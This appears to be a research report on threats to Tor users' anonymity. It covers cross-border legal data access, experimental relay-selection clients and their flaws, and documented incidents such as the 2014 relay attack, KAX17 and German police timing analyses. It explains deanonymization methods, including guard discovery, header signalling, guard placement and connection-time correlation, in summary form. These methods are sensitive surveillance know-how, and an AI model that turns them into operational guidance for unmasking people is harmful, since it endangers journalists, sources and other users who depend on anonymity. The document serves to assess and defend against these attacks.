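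In practice, refusals have been less of an obstacle than these clauses suggest. In 2011 the UK asked the United States for interviews that Boston College had recorded with former members of the Irish Republican Army. The US government argued that courts had no discretion to block such a request. In 2013 an appeals court disagreed, but it still ordered the college to hand over some of the recordings. In another case, Dutch courts turned down an American request to put a suspect under surveillance because there wasn't enough evidence. American agents then investigated him in the Netherlands themselves, and the Dutch agreed to a second request based on what the agents found.

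These cases also suggest that a model should treat partners' refusals as correlated, rather than giving each partner a separate 50% chance of refusing. Whether countries help depends largely on what the request is about. Most would probably help to find a murderer, and many would refuse to help find a journalist's source. The attacker would therefore often get nearly all of its partners or hardly any.

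Delay is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use a treaty against Tor. In Canada, according to Geist (2026), the police send a request to the Department of Justice, which forwards it to its counterpart abroad. The counterpart gets an order from a local court and serves it on the company that holds the records. This takes months, whereas Tor circuits usually last minutes. Records of who rented a server may still exist by then, but detailed records of packet timing probably won't, unless somebody had a reason to keep them. A treaty could be more useful for arranging surveillance in advance, when the police already have a suspect.

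Treaties also deal with evidence for criminal cases, and intelligence agencies can share what they collect without them, so the absence of a treaty is weak evidence that two governments don't cooperate. Cortes accepts that much surveillance ignores the law, but defends studying treaties partly because they are documented, unlike secret arrangements. A treaty that requires a government to hand over evidence also doesn't require it to make a keyholder approve a job.

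### Direct orders to companies

Since 2015, several governments have created ways to seek data from companies directly. The main obstacle had been an American law, the Stored Communications Act, which forbids US providers to give the content of communications to foreign governments. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which allows exceptions for countries that sign an agreement with the United States. The Act also confirmed that American authorities can demand data from providers under their jurisdiction wherever the data is stored (Daskal 2026, *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*).

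The first agreement, with the UK, took effect in 2022. British authorities made 20,104 requests under it in two years, about 27 a day (Deedman and Propp, 2025, *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement*). Most used interception warrants, which cover both stored messages and live communications. The agreement removes legal barriers but doesn't oblige companies to comply, and the UK can't use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States.

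Australia's agreement followed in 2024. Cortes's corrupt agency could now try sending an order straight to an American provider, as long as it could present the case as a serious crime. It couldn't lawfully target the journalist if she was American, but it could target a suspected source in Australia. That would help the agency more if it already had a suspect than if it was still looking for one among many people.

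The European Union's e-Evidence rules took effect on 18 August 2026. An authority in one member state can now send an order for data directly to a provider's representative in another, wherever the data is stored. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. ZwillGen's *EU e-Evidence* (2026), a law firm's guide for American companies, notes that a provider can fall under the rules without an office or a server in Europe, for example if it has many users there.

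An American company that receives a European order for someone's messages may still break US law by obeying it. An agreement between the EU and the United States would solve this, but DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) reports that the talks are frozen. It predicts that companies caught between the two legal systems will fall back on the old treaties. The paper draws on two workshops whose participants included officials and industry representatives. Microsoft, which has an interest in the outcome, funded the paper.

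In the graph, these laws add arrows from a government directly to a foreign company, bypassing the company's own government. Neither a map of treaties nor a map of server locations shows them. Their strength varies, as a dispute between Canada and the French hosting company OVHcloud illustrates.

In April 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for customer information linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, the UK and Australia. The order named both OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary and its French parent, which said it had no operations in Canada and that French law forbade it to comply. An Ontario court upheld the order against both companies in 2025. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critique by a Canadian lawyer, explains that the judge considered a "virtual presence" in Canada enough for the order to cover the parent. One reason was that OVHcloud's website presented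 the group as a single global business. The judge also ruled that the police could choose between a treaty request and a direct order.

A graph based on where companies are registered would give Canada power over only the Canadian subsidiary. Under the court's reasoning, the graph also has an arrow from Canada to the French parent, and through it to servers in three other countries. The lawyer argues that this is bad law, because a subsidiary doesn't control its parent and marketing language doesn't prove who controls data.

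So far Canada has had little power to make OVHcloud hand over customer data. According to heise's *Canadian Court*, OVHcloud's lawyer said that if the company complied, those responsible could face six months in prison and fines of €90,000 per violation in France. Canada has since charged both companies with failing to obey the order and with obstructing justice. *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud* (Boero, 2026) reported on 3 August 2026, more than two years after the original order, that the company was preparing its defence. According to the company's account in CyberInsider's *OVHcloud charged in Canada over customer data production order*, French authorities had indicated that they could process a treaty request within weeks.

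## Trials of routing around suspect networks and countries

Tor's rules keep related relays out of the same circuit but ignore the networks that carry traffic to the guard and from the exit. Several research groups have built clients that try to predict those networks and reject a circuit if one autonomous system (AS) is likely to be at both ends. These clients greatly reduced exposure in their designers' own tests. Later work found that most of them gave attackers new ways to locate users or to become their guards.

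### Checking both ends for a shared network

For this check, the client lists the ASes on the routes between itself and each of its guards, and those on the routes between each possible exit and the destination. It then discards every pair of guard and exit whose lists overlap, and chooses from the remaining pairs.

Listing the exit-side routes is the hard part. Tor had about 1,000 exits when researchers designed these clients, and a client can't measure routes from machines it doesn't control. Asking an online service to predict them would reveal the destination to that service. Akhoondi, Yu and Madhyastha estimated in *LASTor* (2012) that a full set of precalculated routes would take about 500 MB and need constant updating. Their client instead downloads 13 MB of data about links between ASes and the lengths of routes, plus 1.5 MB a week, and predicts the routes itself.

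LASTor collects every AS on any plausible route of the right length instead of guessing the exact route, so it is less likely to miss an AS. The researchers tested this on measured routes, with internet routers standing in for Tor relays. For the median pair of user and destination, Tor's subnet rule missed 57% of the guard-exit pairs that had an AS in common, while LASTor missed 11%. But LASTor also discarded about 45% of all candidate pairs, many of them harmless.

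LASTor was also more likely to choose geographically short circuits, which cut the median delay by 25%. But it chose relays without considering their bandwidth, and Akhoondi and colleagues acknowledged that widespread use could unbalance the load across the network.

Astoria, the 2016 client built by Nithyanand and colleagues, takes bandwidth into account and checks routes in both directions. It can also treat all ASes with one owner, or all those in one country, as a single attacker. If it finds no safe pair of relays, it spreads its circuits so that no attacker sees too many of them. Suppose one carrier can watch any circuit through guard 1 or guard 2, and another can watch any circuit through guard 3. A client that used the three guards equally would expose two-thirds of its circuits to the first carrier. If it used guard 3 half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, neither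 carrier would see more than half.

In tests from ten countries, Astoria reduced the share of circuits exposed to a single AS from 40% to 2%, and the share exposed to ASes with a common owner from 42% to 5%. The share exposed to the user's own state fell from 85% to 25%. The improvement was much smaller in the United States because American networks were so common at both ends of the circuits.

The median page took 8.3 seconds to load with Astoria, compared with 5.9 seconds with ordinary Tor. Tor normally builds circuits in advance, but Astoria has to wait until it knows the destination and then work out the routes.

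The 2% figure is probably too low. Nithyanand and colleagues judged Astoria's circuits using the same route predictions that Astoria had used to choose them, so the figure mainly reflects how often the client couldn't find a pair that looked safe. They cite a separate test in which 65% to 85% of measured routes were among the predicted ones. Each circuit uses four routes, one in each direction at each end. If the errors were independent, all four real routes would be among the predictions for only 18% to 52% of circuits. Some of the misses would put the same AS at both ends of a circuit, though most wouldn't.

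### Avoiding a few large carriers

*DeNASA* (Barton and Wright, 2016) removed the delay by choosing circuits without knowing the destination. Barton and Wright simulated Tor users in 92 networks and found the same AS at both ends of 34.4% of connections. Eight large carriers accounted for nearly all of these cases. An attacker who could use only those eight would have been at both ends of 33.8% of all connections.

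Their client rejects a guard if Level 3 or Telia, the two most exposed carriers, is on the predicted route to it. If any of the eight carriers is on the route to the client's guard, the client rejects exits from which that carrier would be on 10% or more of the routes to a sample of popular websites. The guard rule alone reduced exposure to 21.7%, the exit rule alone to 14.7%, and both together to 8.8%. Pages loaded about as fast as with ordinary Tor.

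Barton and Wright defended their route predictions by showing that the predictions were right 90% of the time about whether a given carrier was on a measured route. This is weak evidence, because the carriers were absent 100 to 1,000 times as often as they were present. A method that always answered "absent" would have been right at least 99% of the time. For some carriers, the predictions missed many of the routes that included them.

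Avoiding Level 3 and Telia also moves traffic to the other six carriers. An attacker who expected this could watch those six instead. The guard rule alone might then bring no benefit, though the two rules together would still help.

### Choosing guards that are hard to hijack

These clients look for attackers who are already on the route. *Counter-RAPTOR* (Sun, Edmundson and colleagues, 2017) deals with attackers who get onto it by sending false BGP announcements. In the 2014 Indosat incident, the false announcements that affected Tor relays covered exactly the same address blocks as the genuine ones. Each network that receives both announcements uses the route it prefers, so such an attack diverts only some of a guard's users.

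The researchers gave each guard's network a resilience score, which is the probability that a given client's traffic would still reach the guard during such an attack. The score against one attacker is 1 if the client's network prefers its route to the guard, and 0 if it prefers its route to the attacker. If the two are equally attractive, the score is

p(guard) / (p(guard) + p(attacker))

where each p is the number of equally good routes to that network. With three good routes to the guard and one to the attacker, the score is 0.75. Averaging over every AS that could launch the attack gives the client's overall score for that guard.

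The hosting company OVH had 339 Tor relays but an average score of only 0.41, so an attacker could expect to divert nearly 60% of clients. The score depended heavily on the client's location. It was about 0.8 for a fifth of client networks and 0.3 or less for another fifth.

Counter-RAPTOR's client favours guards that have both high bandwidth and a high score from its own location. This improved clients' chances of escaping a hijack by up to 36% on average, and by up to 166% for some clients. These are relative gains, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.8 would count as a 167% improvement. The method doesn't help if the attacker announces a smaller, more specific block of addresses, because every network would prefer that route.

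### Choosing by probability of control

*Avoiding The Man on the Wire* uses the graphs of shared control described in the previous section. The client scores each guard by the chance that no attacker can watch the route to it, and each exit by the chance that no attacker can watch both ends. It then chooses among the best-scoring relays according to bandwidth. Users can trade security for speed by setting how many relays qualify.

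The researchers tested this in simulation against The Man, the general-purpose attacker introduced with those graphs. If everyone on Tor used the new method, the chance that a web user in a popular US network would have at least one exposed connection in a week fell from about 70% to 40%. A second version is for a minority who want to blend in with ordinary users. For a user of a single chat server, it cut the risk from 68% to about 20% if the client chose exits in the ordinary way, and to about 10% if it chose them by trust as well. The median time to download a small file rose from 2.2 seconds to 2.7 and 3.8 seconds respectively.

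The gains against countries were smaller. Among connections where the user and the site were in different countries, the share that a single country could watch at both ends fell from 24% to 17%.

Users may also be wrong about their attackers, so the researchers repeated the simulation with eight other attackers while the client was still configured for The Man. The web user's risk stayed between 40% and 49% against seven of them, but reached 68% against the eighth, which had an independent chance of watching each route, regardless of who owned the networks on it. The method helps largely by accounting for which routes share an owner, which doesn't help against such an attacker.

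### How choices reveal the user's location

A client that chooses relays based on the routes from its own network will choose differently from clients elsewhere, so an attacker who observes enough of its choices can work out where it is.

*Avoiding The Man on the Wire* demonstrated this in simulations of Astoria. The attacker runs web servers in many networks, plus four fast relays with a combined 3.3% chance of being a circuit's middle relay. When Alice visits one of the attacker's sites, the page makes her browser load images from all the others. Astoria chooses circuits to suit each destination, so the attacker sees which exit she uses for each one. Occasionally, one of the attacker's relays is her middle relay and reveals one of her guards.

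The attacker had identified all three of the client's guards 30% of the time after 100 destinations and 94% of the time after 300. The attacker could then compare the client's guards and exits with those that a client in each of 389 networks would have been likely to choose. This left less uncertainty about the client's network than a choice among 16 equally likely networks after 300 destinations, and less than a choice among six after 1,000. A browser can open these connections in parallel, so the attack could take seconds. It identifies Alice's internet provider, and someone with access to the provider's records could then identify her.

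Nithyanand and colleagues had considered this danger and dismissed it. They calculated that a hostile middle relay had less than a one in a trillion chance of seeing enough of a user's circuits to identify both the user's network and the destination's. It would need to see at least six of the same user's circuits, and even the fastest relay was the middle relay on only 0.7% of circuits. Their result is compatible with the other calculation, which assumes a different but realistic attacker who runs the destinations. That attacker sees every exit directly and needs middle relays only to discover the guards.

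An honest website can also expose an Astoria user. Loading the front page of a popular site typically took eight circuits, because the page drew on servers in several networks. A carrier might see the exit's connection to the site on one circuit and Alice's connection to her guard on another. It can link the two by their timing and the page's known traffic pattern, even though it isn't at both ends of either circuit. In simulations of 2,573 sites, the median share of visits exposed to ordinary correlation was 3%, but 20% were exposed to this cross-circuit attack. Using one guard would prevent the attack but leave Astoria with fewer safe pairs of guard and exit.

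Other designs also leak information about which network a client is in. *RPKI-Based Location-Unaware Tor Guard Relay Selection Algorithms* (Lu, Sun and Sun, 2025) cites an analysis of DeNASA in which an attacker who had seen three of a client's guard choices was typically as uncertain about the client's network as if there were two equally likely candidates.

The trust-based method limits this by grouping client locations into 200 clusters. Each client chooses relays as if it were in its cluster's representative network, so its choices reveal only the cluster. The smallest cluster contains more than 10 million addresses. But the client then checks routes from the representative network, and these may differ from the routes from its own network.

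### How attackers can supply the favoured relays

If clients prefer relays in certain places, an attacker can improve the odds of being chosen by running relays there. Suppose Tor has 100 guards of equal bandwidth, and Alice's traffic to 95 of them passes through a carrier she wants to avoid. An attacker adds five more guards of the same bandwidth. Under ordinary selection, Alice's client has a 5 in 105 chance of choosing one of the attacker's guards, wherever they are. If her client accepts only guards it can reach without going through the carrier, and all five of the attacker's guards qualify, the chance rises to 5 in 10.

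| Alice's rule | Attacker's guards behind the carrier | Attacker's guards avoiding the carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Only guards that avoid the carrier | 0% | 50% |
| Prefer guards that avoid the carrier, but give no guard more than five times its ordinary chance | 3.8% | 23.8% |

The limit in the last row halves the attacker's chance in the worst case. But with that limit, Alice can choose the ten guards that avoid the carrier at most 48% of the time, so the carrier can watch her connection more than half the time.

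This is called a guard placement attack, and it is why DeNASA's guard rule avoids only two carriers. If the rule had avoided all eight, three-quarters of simulated clients would have had at most 51 of the 771 guards to choose from. If an attacker had then added ten suitable guards of average bandwidth, such a client would have had at least a 16% chance of choosing one of them, compared with 1.3% under ordinary selection. Even when the rule avoided only two carriers, 6% of clients had 100 guards or fewer to choose from.

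Akhoondi and colleagues had anticipated a version of this when they designed LASTor. It prefers relays near the straight line between the user and the destination, so an attacker could rent many servers there. They simulated an attacker who controlled the 5% of relays nearest the line and then made 25 copies of each. The share of circuits with at least one hostile relay rose from about 35% to over 65%. LASTor therefore divides the map into squares two degrees wide and chooses squares before relays, which removed the benefit of adding relays in the same place. However, a relay alone in its square then gets as much traffic as all the relays combined in a crowded square at a similar distance.

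*Guard Placement Attacks on Path Selection Algorithms for Tor* (Wan, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) showed that LASTor, DeNASA and Counter-RAPTOR were all vulnerable despite their precautions. In one attack, guards with 0.216% of Tor's bandwidth had an average 18% chance of being selected, 84 times their chance under Tor's normal rules.

A keyholder scheme could have the same weakness. If it reserved a key for a country with only two eligible institutions and chose between them at random, an attacker who controlled one of them would have a 50% chance of getting that key.

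### Repairs that limit or ignore location

*CLAPS* (Rochet, Wails and colleagues, 2020) let clients in different places choose relays differently, within limits. The directory authorities calculate separate relay weights for groups of client locations. They solve an optimisation problem to find the weights that best achieve a security goal, such as resistance to hijacking, without overloading relays. One constraint limits how much a client's choices can reveal about its location, and another limits how far any relay's chance of being chosen can rise above normal. CLAPS also dealt with the slow downloads caused by earlier designs such as Counter-RAPTOR, which could increase median download times by 28.7% when guard bandwidth was scarce.

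The limits make the trade-off explicit but don't remove it. Lu and colleagues point out that stricter limits on what a client's choices can reveal leave it less free to choose relays that suit its location.

Lu and colleagues instead proposed a rule that is the same for everyone. It relies on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system in which the holder of an address block can publish a signed record of which AS may announce it. Other networks can then drop announcements that don't match these records. Such records covered the addresses of 47% of Tor's guards in January 2021 and 71% in May 2024.

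In the simpler of the two methods, the authorities multiply the weight of guards without a signed record by a discount factor, such as 0.5. In a simulation of Tor at 80% of its guard capacity, this gave 90% of clients a guard with a signed record. A separate performance simulation found no noticeable slowdown. Every client uses the same weights, so a client's choice of guard reveals nothing about its location.

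An attacker would gain little by placing relays strategically, because the favoured property is common. If guards with records have 71% of the capacity and the other guards' weights are halved, an attacker whose guards all have records increases its share by a factor of only 1.17, compared with 10.5 in the carrier example.

The second method also considers whether the client's network and the guard's network drop false announcements. A signed record protects the connection only if other networks act on it, so the method tries to pair a network that has records with one that checks them. It sorts clients into four groups by their network's status and weights guards differently for each group, but no guard gets more than five times its normal chance of being chosen. About 48% of clients ended up with a matching guard. The average transfer took 1.8 seconds longer than the normal 12 seconds.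 A client's choice of guards could reveal its group, which would matter more if a group became very small.

Researchers disagree about how many networks drop false announcements, so it is unclear how much protection either method would provide. Depending on the data source, between 3% and 71% of Tor's guards are in networks that drop them. Both methods also target only attacks in which an AS falsely claims to be the origin of a guard's addresses. Neither stops a carrier legitimately on the route from watching traffic.

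### Proving that traffic avoided a country

Tor users can tell their client not to use relays in certain countries, but traffic between the remaining relays may still pass through those countries. *DeTor* (Li, Herwig and Levin, 2017) found that only 12% of circuits without American relays could be shown to have avoided the United States. The other 88% may also have avoided it, but the user had no proof.

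DeTor's proof relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose two relays are 1,000 kilometres apart, and the shortest detour through the country Alice wants to avoid is 6,000 kilometres. A round trip that took the detour in even one direction would cover at least 7,000 kilometres and take at least 35 milliseconds. If the measured time is 20 milliseconds, the traffic can't have gone through that country. If it is 50 milliseconds, the traffic may have taken the detour or may have waited at a busy relay, so the client has to reject the circuit.

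DeTor can apply the same reasoning to a whole circuit to show that traffic never entered a given country, which helps against a censor, or that no country was on both the guard side and the exit side, which helps against correlation. It doesn't need a map of internet routing, so the map errors that undermine LASTor and Astoria don't affect it.

It can't rule out the user's own country, or one so close to the circuit that a detour would add almost no time. It also depends on knowing where the relays are. And it proves only where the traffic travelled, so a government that can compel a foreign carrier to share its records may still get what it wants.

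Kohls, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *On the Challenges of Geographical Avoidance for Tor*, examined how well this approach works on real connections. Cables don't run in straight lines and routers add delay, so a test based on the physical minimum rejects many harmless circuits. They used observed transmission behaviour instead, and their system rejected 22% fewer circuits than existing systems. They also warned against relying on unverified relay locations, which their prototype, TrilateraTor, checks with timing measurements.

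The change makes avoidance more practical but replaces the stricter test's proof with an estimate. If a client assumes that traffic moves at typical speeds, an unusually fast connection could take a detour without exceeding the time limit.

### Why Tor has not adopted these designs

Tor has adopted none of them. According to Lu and colleagues, its default path selection in 2025 still relied on relays' flags and consensus weights. The family and subnet rules remain its only checks for common control.

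Many researchers think this leaves out too much. Sun and colleagues, who demonstrated the routing attacks that Counter-RAPTOR was designed to resist, concluded that it is dangerous to analyse Tor without considering how the internet routes its traffic. In measured routes, a single AS appeared at both ends of roughly a tenth to a fifth of circuits, and Tor's rules do almost nothing to prevent this. *Avoiding The Man on the Wire* exposed Astoria's flaws, but it proposed to remedy them with a better model of networks, shared by large groups of users.

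Perry argues in Proposal 354 that even the family and subnet rules reveal too much about users' guards to be worth keeping in full. Rules based on location create more differences between users for an attacker to notice. Someone would also have to maintain a map of internet routes that every client trusts, and evidence on route prediction suggests the map would often be wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about which attackers are more likely. Barton and Wright thought that running hostile relays was probably cheaper than attacking from within a network, while Nithyanand and colleagues said it was not yet clear which was the larger threat. Anyone can rent a server, but few organisations control a major carrier. A rule that makes carriers less dangerous but gives a well-placed relay 84 times its normal chance of selection is therefore a bad choice for most users. It could still suit someone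 whose main enemy is a particular carrier, if few others used it and attackers had no reason to place relays to exploit it.

The evidence supports the Tor developers' doubts about rules that each client tailors to its own location, but it counts much less against rules that treat all clients alike. Giving less weight to guards without signed records would require no change to clients and no map of routes, and it would not make the choice of guard depend on the exit. Carriers could still watch the circuits that already pass through them.

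## Recorded incidents: undeclared operators, police cases and concentration

Simulations and route measurements estimate how often an attacker could see both ends of a Tor circuit. There is much less evidence on whether anyone has done this to real users, and it consists of criminal cases, a few press investigations and groups of relays that the Tor Project has detected.

### The relays of 2014

On 30 January 2014, about 115 fast relays joined Tor without disclosing that they had one operator. Their addresses were all in two /16 blocks, so the subnet rule still allowed a circuit to include one relay from each. The Tor Project removed them on 4 July. Its blog post *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014) put their combined share of guard capacity at about 6.4%.

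The attack targeted onion services. To visit one, a client must first fetch the service's description from a relay that acts as a directory. If that relay belonged to the group, it sent the service's name back along the circuit, encoded as a pattern in the headers of Tor's cells. Honest relays never sent such patterns towards a client. If the client's guard also belonged to the group, it could read the name and link it to the user's internet address. The attackers probably used the same method to try to locate the services when the services' operators published descriptions.

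The attackers could not see which pages a user read, or even whether the user went on to visit the service. The Tor Project found no evidence that the attackers ran exit relays, so they probably didn't track visits to ordinary websites.

Under the guard settings of the time, a typical client would have picked about ten new guards while the group was active. If the group had held 6.4% of guard capacity throughout, that client would have had a 48% chance of picking at least one of the group's relays. The attack also required the client to use one of the group's directories.

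One of the Tor Project's scanners had reported the relays when they joined, but the developers decided that the relays made up too small a share of the network to act on. The developers looked for this attack only after months of questioning the researchers behind a cancelled conference talk, who eventually hinted at how headers could carry a signal. The Tor Project removed the relays, blocked this way of signalling, and formed a group to watch for suspicious relays.

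At the time, arma could only guess that these researchers were responsible. *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* (Perry, 2023) attributes the attack to a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helped the FBI. Perry suspects that the FBI was simply interested in what the group's logs happened to contain.

### The exit group of 2020 and KAX17

In August 2020, nusenu revealed that a single attacker had controlled roughly 23% of Tor's exit capacity that May (Paganini, 2021, *KAX17 threat actor is attempting to deanonymize Tor users*). The attacker was probably the group nusenu calls BTCMITM20. According to The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays*, that group used its exits to replace Bitcoin addresses in web traffic, redirecting users' payments to itself.

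This kind of theft requires only an exit, and the thief doesn't need to know who the user is. Testers can detect it by sending traffic through an exit and checking whether it comes back altered. They can't detect a relay that only records traffic, because it alters nothing.

That makes KAX17, a much longer-lived group, harder to assess. In 2019 nusenu noticed a pattern among relays that gave no contact details, and later traced the group back to 2017. At its peak it included more than 900 of Tor's 9,000 to 10,000 relays, in more than 50 ASes. At one point a client had a 16% chance of picking one of them as its guard, a 35% chance as its middle relay, and up to a 5% chance as its exit.

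The group had not declared a family and used many networks, so Tor's rules would rarely have kept its relays out of the same circuit. At those shares, it could have held both ends of up to 0.8% of circuits. All of those circuits would have belonged to users with one of its guards, and most of these users would have used one of its exits within a day of heavy use.

The group's large share of middle relays suggests a different aim. A middle relay can see the guard, so an attacker with many middle relays has a good chance of learning which guard an onion service uses. Neal Krawetz, an independent researcher, told The Record that the group's relays could help identify onion services and their users.

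The directory authorities removed many of KAX17's relays in October 2019. The Tor Project removed the group's exits in October 2020, another batch of its relays in October 2021, and several hundred more in November 2021. Gizmodo reports that the group seemed to start rebuilding immediately after the 2019 and November 2021 removals. New exits without contact details also appeared straight after the 2020 removal, but nusenu could not link them to KAX17.

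Nobody has established who ran KAX17. The Record points to a state, because hundreds of fast servers around the world cost a lot and brought in no money. nusenu thought an academic project unlikely, since researchers usually run fewer than 100 relays, in one or two networks and for a limited time. Whoever ran KAX17 also used an early contact address to join a Tor mailing list and argue against removing the relays.

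None of this proves that KAX17 identified anyone. nusenu wrote that the group was in a position to carry out attacks but that there was no evidence it had done so. Even the claim that one group ran these relays is inferred from their shared features, although the Tor Project found the inference strong enough to act on. Investigators look for relays that arrive in bulk, omit contact details or resemble one another in other ways. Any of these signs can be innocent. More careful operators would be harder to spot, so the groups that investigators have found are probably among the less careful ones.

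### The German police cases

*Update on an upcoming German broadcasting story about Tor/Onion Services* (fernandes, 2024) reports that the German broadcaster NDR contacted the Tor Project on 9 September 2024 about a forthcoming story on police measures against Tor users. NDR's reporter said there was evidence that German authorities had located the guards of onion services and used them to identify people, at least between mid-2019 and mid-2021.

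*Law enforcement undermines Tor*, published on marx.wtf, gives more detail, and its author reviewed some of the reporters' documents. A Frankfurt court ordered Telefónica, which runs the O2 network in Germany, to report every customer who connected to a guard that the federal police had named. The order allowed up to three months of surveillance, but the police got what they needed in a few days. Telefónica reportedly deleted the data on everyone else immediately. The author questions how it could do this before anyone knew who the suspect was, and argues that the order had no legal basis.

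A simplified example shows how such a list can lead to one person. Suppose 500 O2 customers use the guard, and the police can check at any moment whether the suspect's onion service is online. If each innocent customer is connected half the time, at random, each check rules out about half of those who remain. After nine checks, about one innocent customer is left. Real customers keep similar hours, so the police would probably need more checks.

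Perry describes a case that worked roughly this way. The target used Ricochet, a chat program that gives each user an onion service, so the attackers could see when the target was online. They discovered the target's guard, which had relatively few users, and then compared connection times. It is unclear how they found the guard. The target's software lacked vanguards, which make a guard harder to find. Tor 0.4.7 later introduced a light version of vanguards for onion services.

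The reporters and the Tor Project described the scale of the problem differently. *Tor Project responded to claims that law enforcement can de-anonymize Tor users* (Paganini, 2024) notes that the reporters had documents on four successful timing analyses. Two of these identified Ricochet users. Daniel Moßbrucker, one of the reporters, said in an interview that the other two involved ordinary onion services. *Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024), written for the Tor Project, said that, based on the limited information they had, they believed one user of the long-retired Ricochet had been affected. It also said that the network was healthy and that people could continue to browse with Tor.

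Perry's threat model has changed since 2023 and now treats at least one Ricochet case as real. It doesn't mention the two ordinary onion services, so the evidence for those cases is still the journalists' account of documents the public can't see.

It is also unclear how the police watched the relays. Paganini reports that the police ran their own servers for months, while marx.wtf cites sources who described widespread monitoring of relays and a sharp rise in the number under surveillance in Germany. The method matters because running a relay gives a clearer view of individual circuits than tapping someone else's.

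nusenu (2024) remarked that the dates sounded familiar and linked to an article on KAX17, but added "maybe, maybe not". KAX17 was active for at least four years, so the overlap is weak evidence that the police had anything to do with it.

Tor's family and subnet rules could not have stopped Telefónica from listing its customers. The police did not need an exit relay, and they got the user's side of the connection from Telefónica, which already carried it.

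### Relays at both ends

In Proposal 354, Perry says there are no known real-world cases of relays using end-to-end correlation without the help of guard discovery and side channels. This supports the proposal's case for relaxing the family and subnet rules. Perry's threat model lists the main known attacks:

| Case | How attackers or investigators made the link |
|---|---|
| The relays of 2014 | One relay put a signal in the headers and another read it |
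| The Ricochet user | They discovered the guard, then compared connection times |
| A bomb threat at Harvard | Campus logs narrowed the suspects to a single Tor user |
| A suspected member of an online group | The FBI sent messages to an account and looked for matching activity on the suspect's Wi-Fi |
| A hosting service for drug markets | Investigators reportedly noticed large amounts of Tor traffic from a German data centre |

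Perry calls the Wi-Fi case the only known use of fine-grained traffic analysis against Tor. An informant had already led the FBI to a suspect, and the FBI was watching a home network rather than running relays.

The 2014 attack is the only one known to have used relays at both ends of a circuit. It involved no guard discovery, because the attackers waited for users to choose their relays as guards. Perry's claim is still correct if the header signal counts as a side channel, as it reasonably does. But the case supports Perry's wider argument less than the claim suggests, because the attackers did benefit from having two relays in one circuit. arma also thought that passively matching traffic patterns would probably have worked just as well, so the attackers may have chosen the signal for convenience.

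The same case does support Perry's other objection to the rules, that they bind only honest operators.

### What the public record would miss

A lack of known cases is only modest evidence that nobody uses relays to correlate Tor traffic. If states had done so in 100 investigations, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 37% chance that none had become public. Cases can stay hidden because relays that passively record traffic behave like any others, and intelligence agencies can use what they learn without going to court.

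Criminal cases are a better source. Perry cites a study of 136 court cases, which found that investigators identified users mainly through the users' own mistakes and that attacks on Tor's protocol were exceptionally rare. But such a study can count only the methods that appear in the case files, and prosecutors don't always disclose how an investigation began.

Some case files don't explain how investigators identified Tor users. A foreign agency claimed in 2019 to have identified the internet addresses of many people who used an onion site that the agency was monitoring or had taken over. Schoen, a consultant to the defence in a related case, asked Tor's mailing list how the agency might have done it (*Looking for information about onion site user deanonymization*, 2021). In an American court filing quoted by marx.wtf, the defence complained that the prosecution said it didn't know how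 investigators had recovered the hidden addresses and would say only that the UK had sent a tip.

The same filing cites emails, released under freedom of information law, in which American agencies discussed a project called "good listener" and documents on "guard research" in 2018. An anonymous Reddit user claimed that the project ran guards and middle relays and unmasked thousands of people. The emails suggest that the agencies were studying guards, but they don't establish that the user's account is true. The Tor Project has called such accounts speculation.

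An adversary could also use internet providers' records without leaving any public trace. Lee and colleagues found a way to locate some onion services without sending them any traffic, so the operator would see no unusual visits. Tor can defend a service against floods of requests by making visitors solve puzzles whose difficulty is public. Changes in difficulty reveal changes in the service's load, and an observer can look for the same changes in providers' coarse traffic records. The method works only when a service is under heavy load, and Lee and colleagues don't suggest that any state has used it.

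The known cases are good evidence that police can identify selected users of onion services, especially when police can provoke traffic or check when a target is online. The cases provide hardly any evidence for or against routine surveillance of people who use Tor to browse ordinary websites.

### How concentrated the declared network is

Operators who openly declare their relays now have larger shares of some positions than KAX17 did. The figures below are for October 2026 and come from 1AEO's *Meet the Heroes Powering Tor's Anonymity Network*, a ranking published by one of the operators in it:

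| Operator | Relays | Share of consensus weight | Largest role | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothingtohide.nl | 664 | 10.5% | 20.7% of exit weight | 1 |
| prsv.ch | 352 | 6.5% | 10.4% of guard weight | 13 |
| 1aeo.com | 1,014 | 6.1% | 8.2% of guard weight | 2 |
| quintex.com | 600 | 3.4% | 10.3% of exit weight | 1 |
| artikel10.org | 149 | 3.3% | 9.9% of exit weight | 2 |

Three operators therefore handle about 41% of exit traffic, if clients choose exits in proportion to these weights. The largest, nothingtohide.nl, also has 7.2% of guard weight. Without the family and subnet rules, it would run both the guard and the exit in about 1.5% of circuits, nearly twice KAX17's highest possible share. Because it declares its relays as a family, the software can prevent this, at least for ordinary circuits.

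The number of relays is a poor guide to these shares. artikel10.org has a quarter as many relays as quintex.com but almost the same weight. About a month earlier, 1AEO listed quintex.com with the same 600 relays but only 1.5% of the weight, less than half its October share.

Counting relays is just as misleading for hosting companies. In late 2025 the German company Hetzner hosted 407 of Tor's more than 9,400 relays, or about 4%. But when Gegenhuber and colleagues measured Tor in 2022, there was a 22.4% chance that Hetzner hosted a user's guard. That share may have changed since then, but 4% probably greatly understates Hetzner's importance.

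For countries, Rahalkar, Virgaonkar and Varadan (2022), in *Analyzing Trends in Tor*, provide a breakdown from around the end of 2021:

| Country | Relays | Share of consensus weight | Chance of hosting the guard | Chance of hosting the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,459 | 34.8% | 33.9% | 39.7% |
| United States | 1,632 | 13.6% | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| Netherlands | 402 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 16.4% |
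| France | 440 | 9.7% | 13.4% | 2.7% |

If clients chose guards and exits independently, about 13% of circuits would have had both in Germany. A government that could monitor every relay in the country would have seen both ends of those circuits, wherever the user lived. Documents on four German timing analyses don't show that Germany had anything like this coverage.

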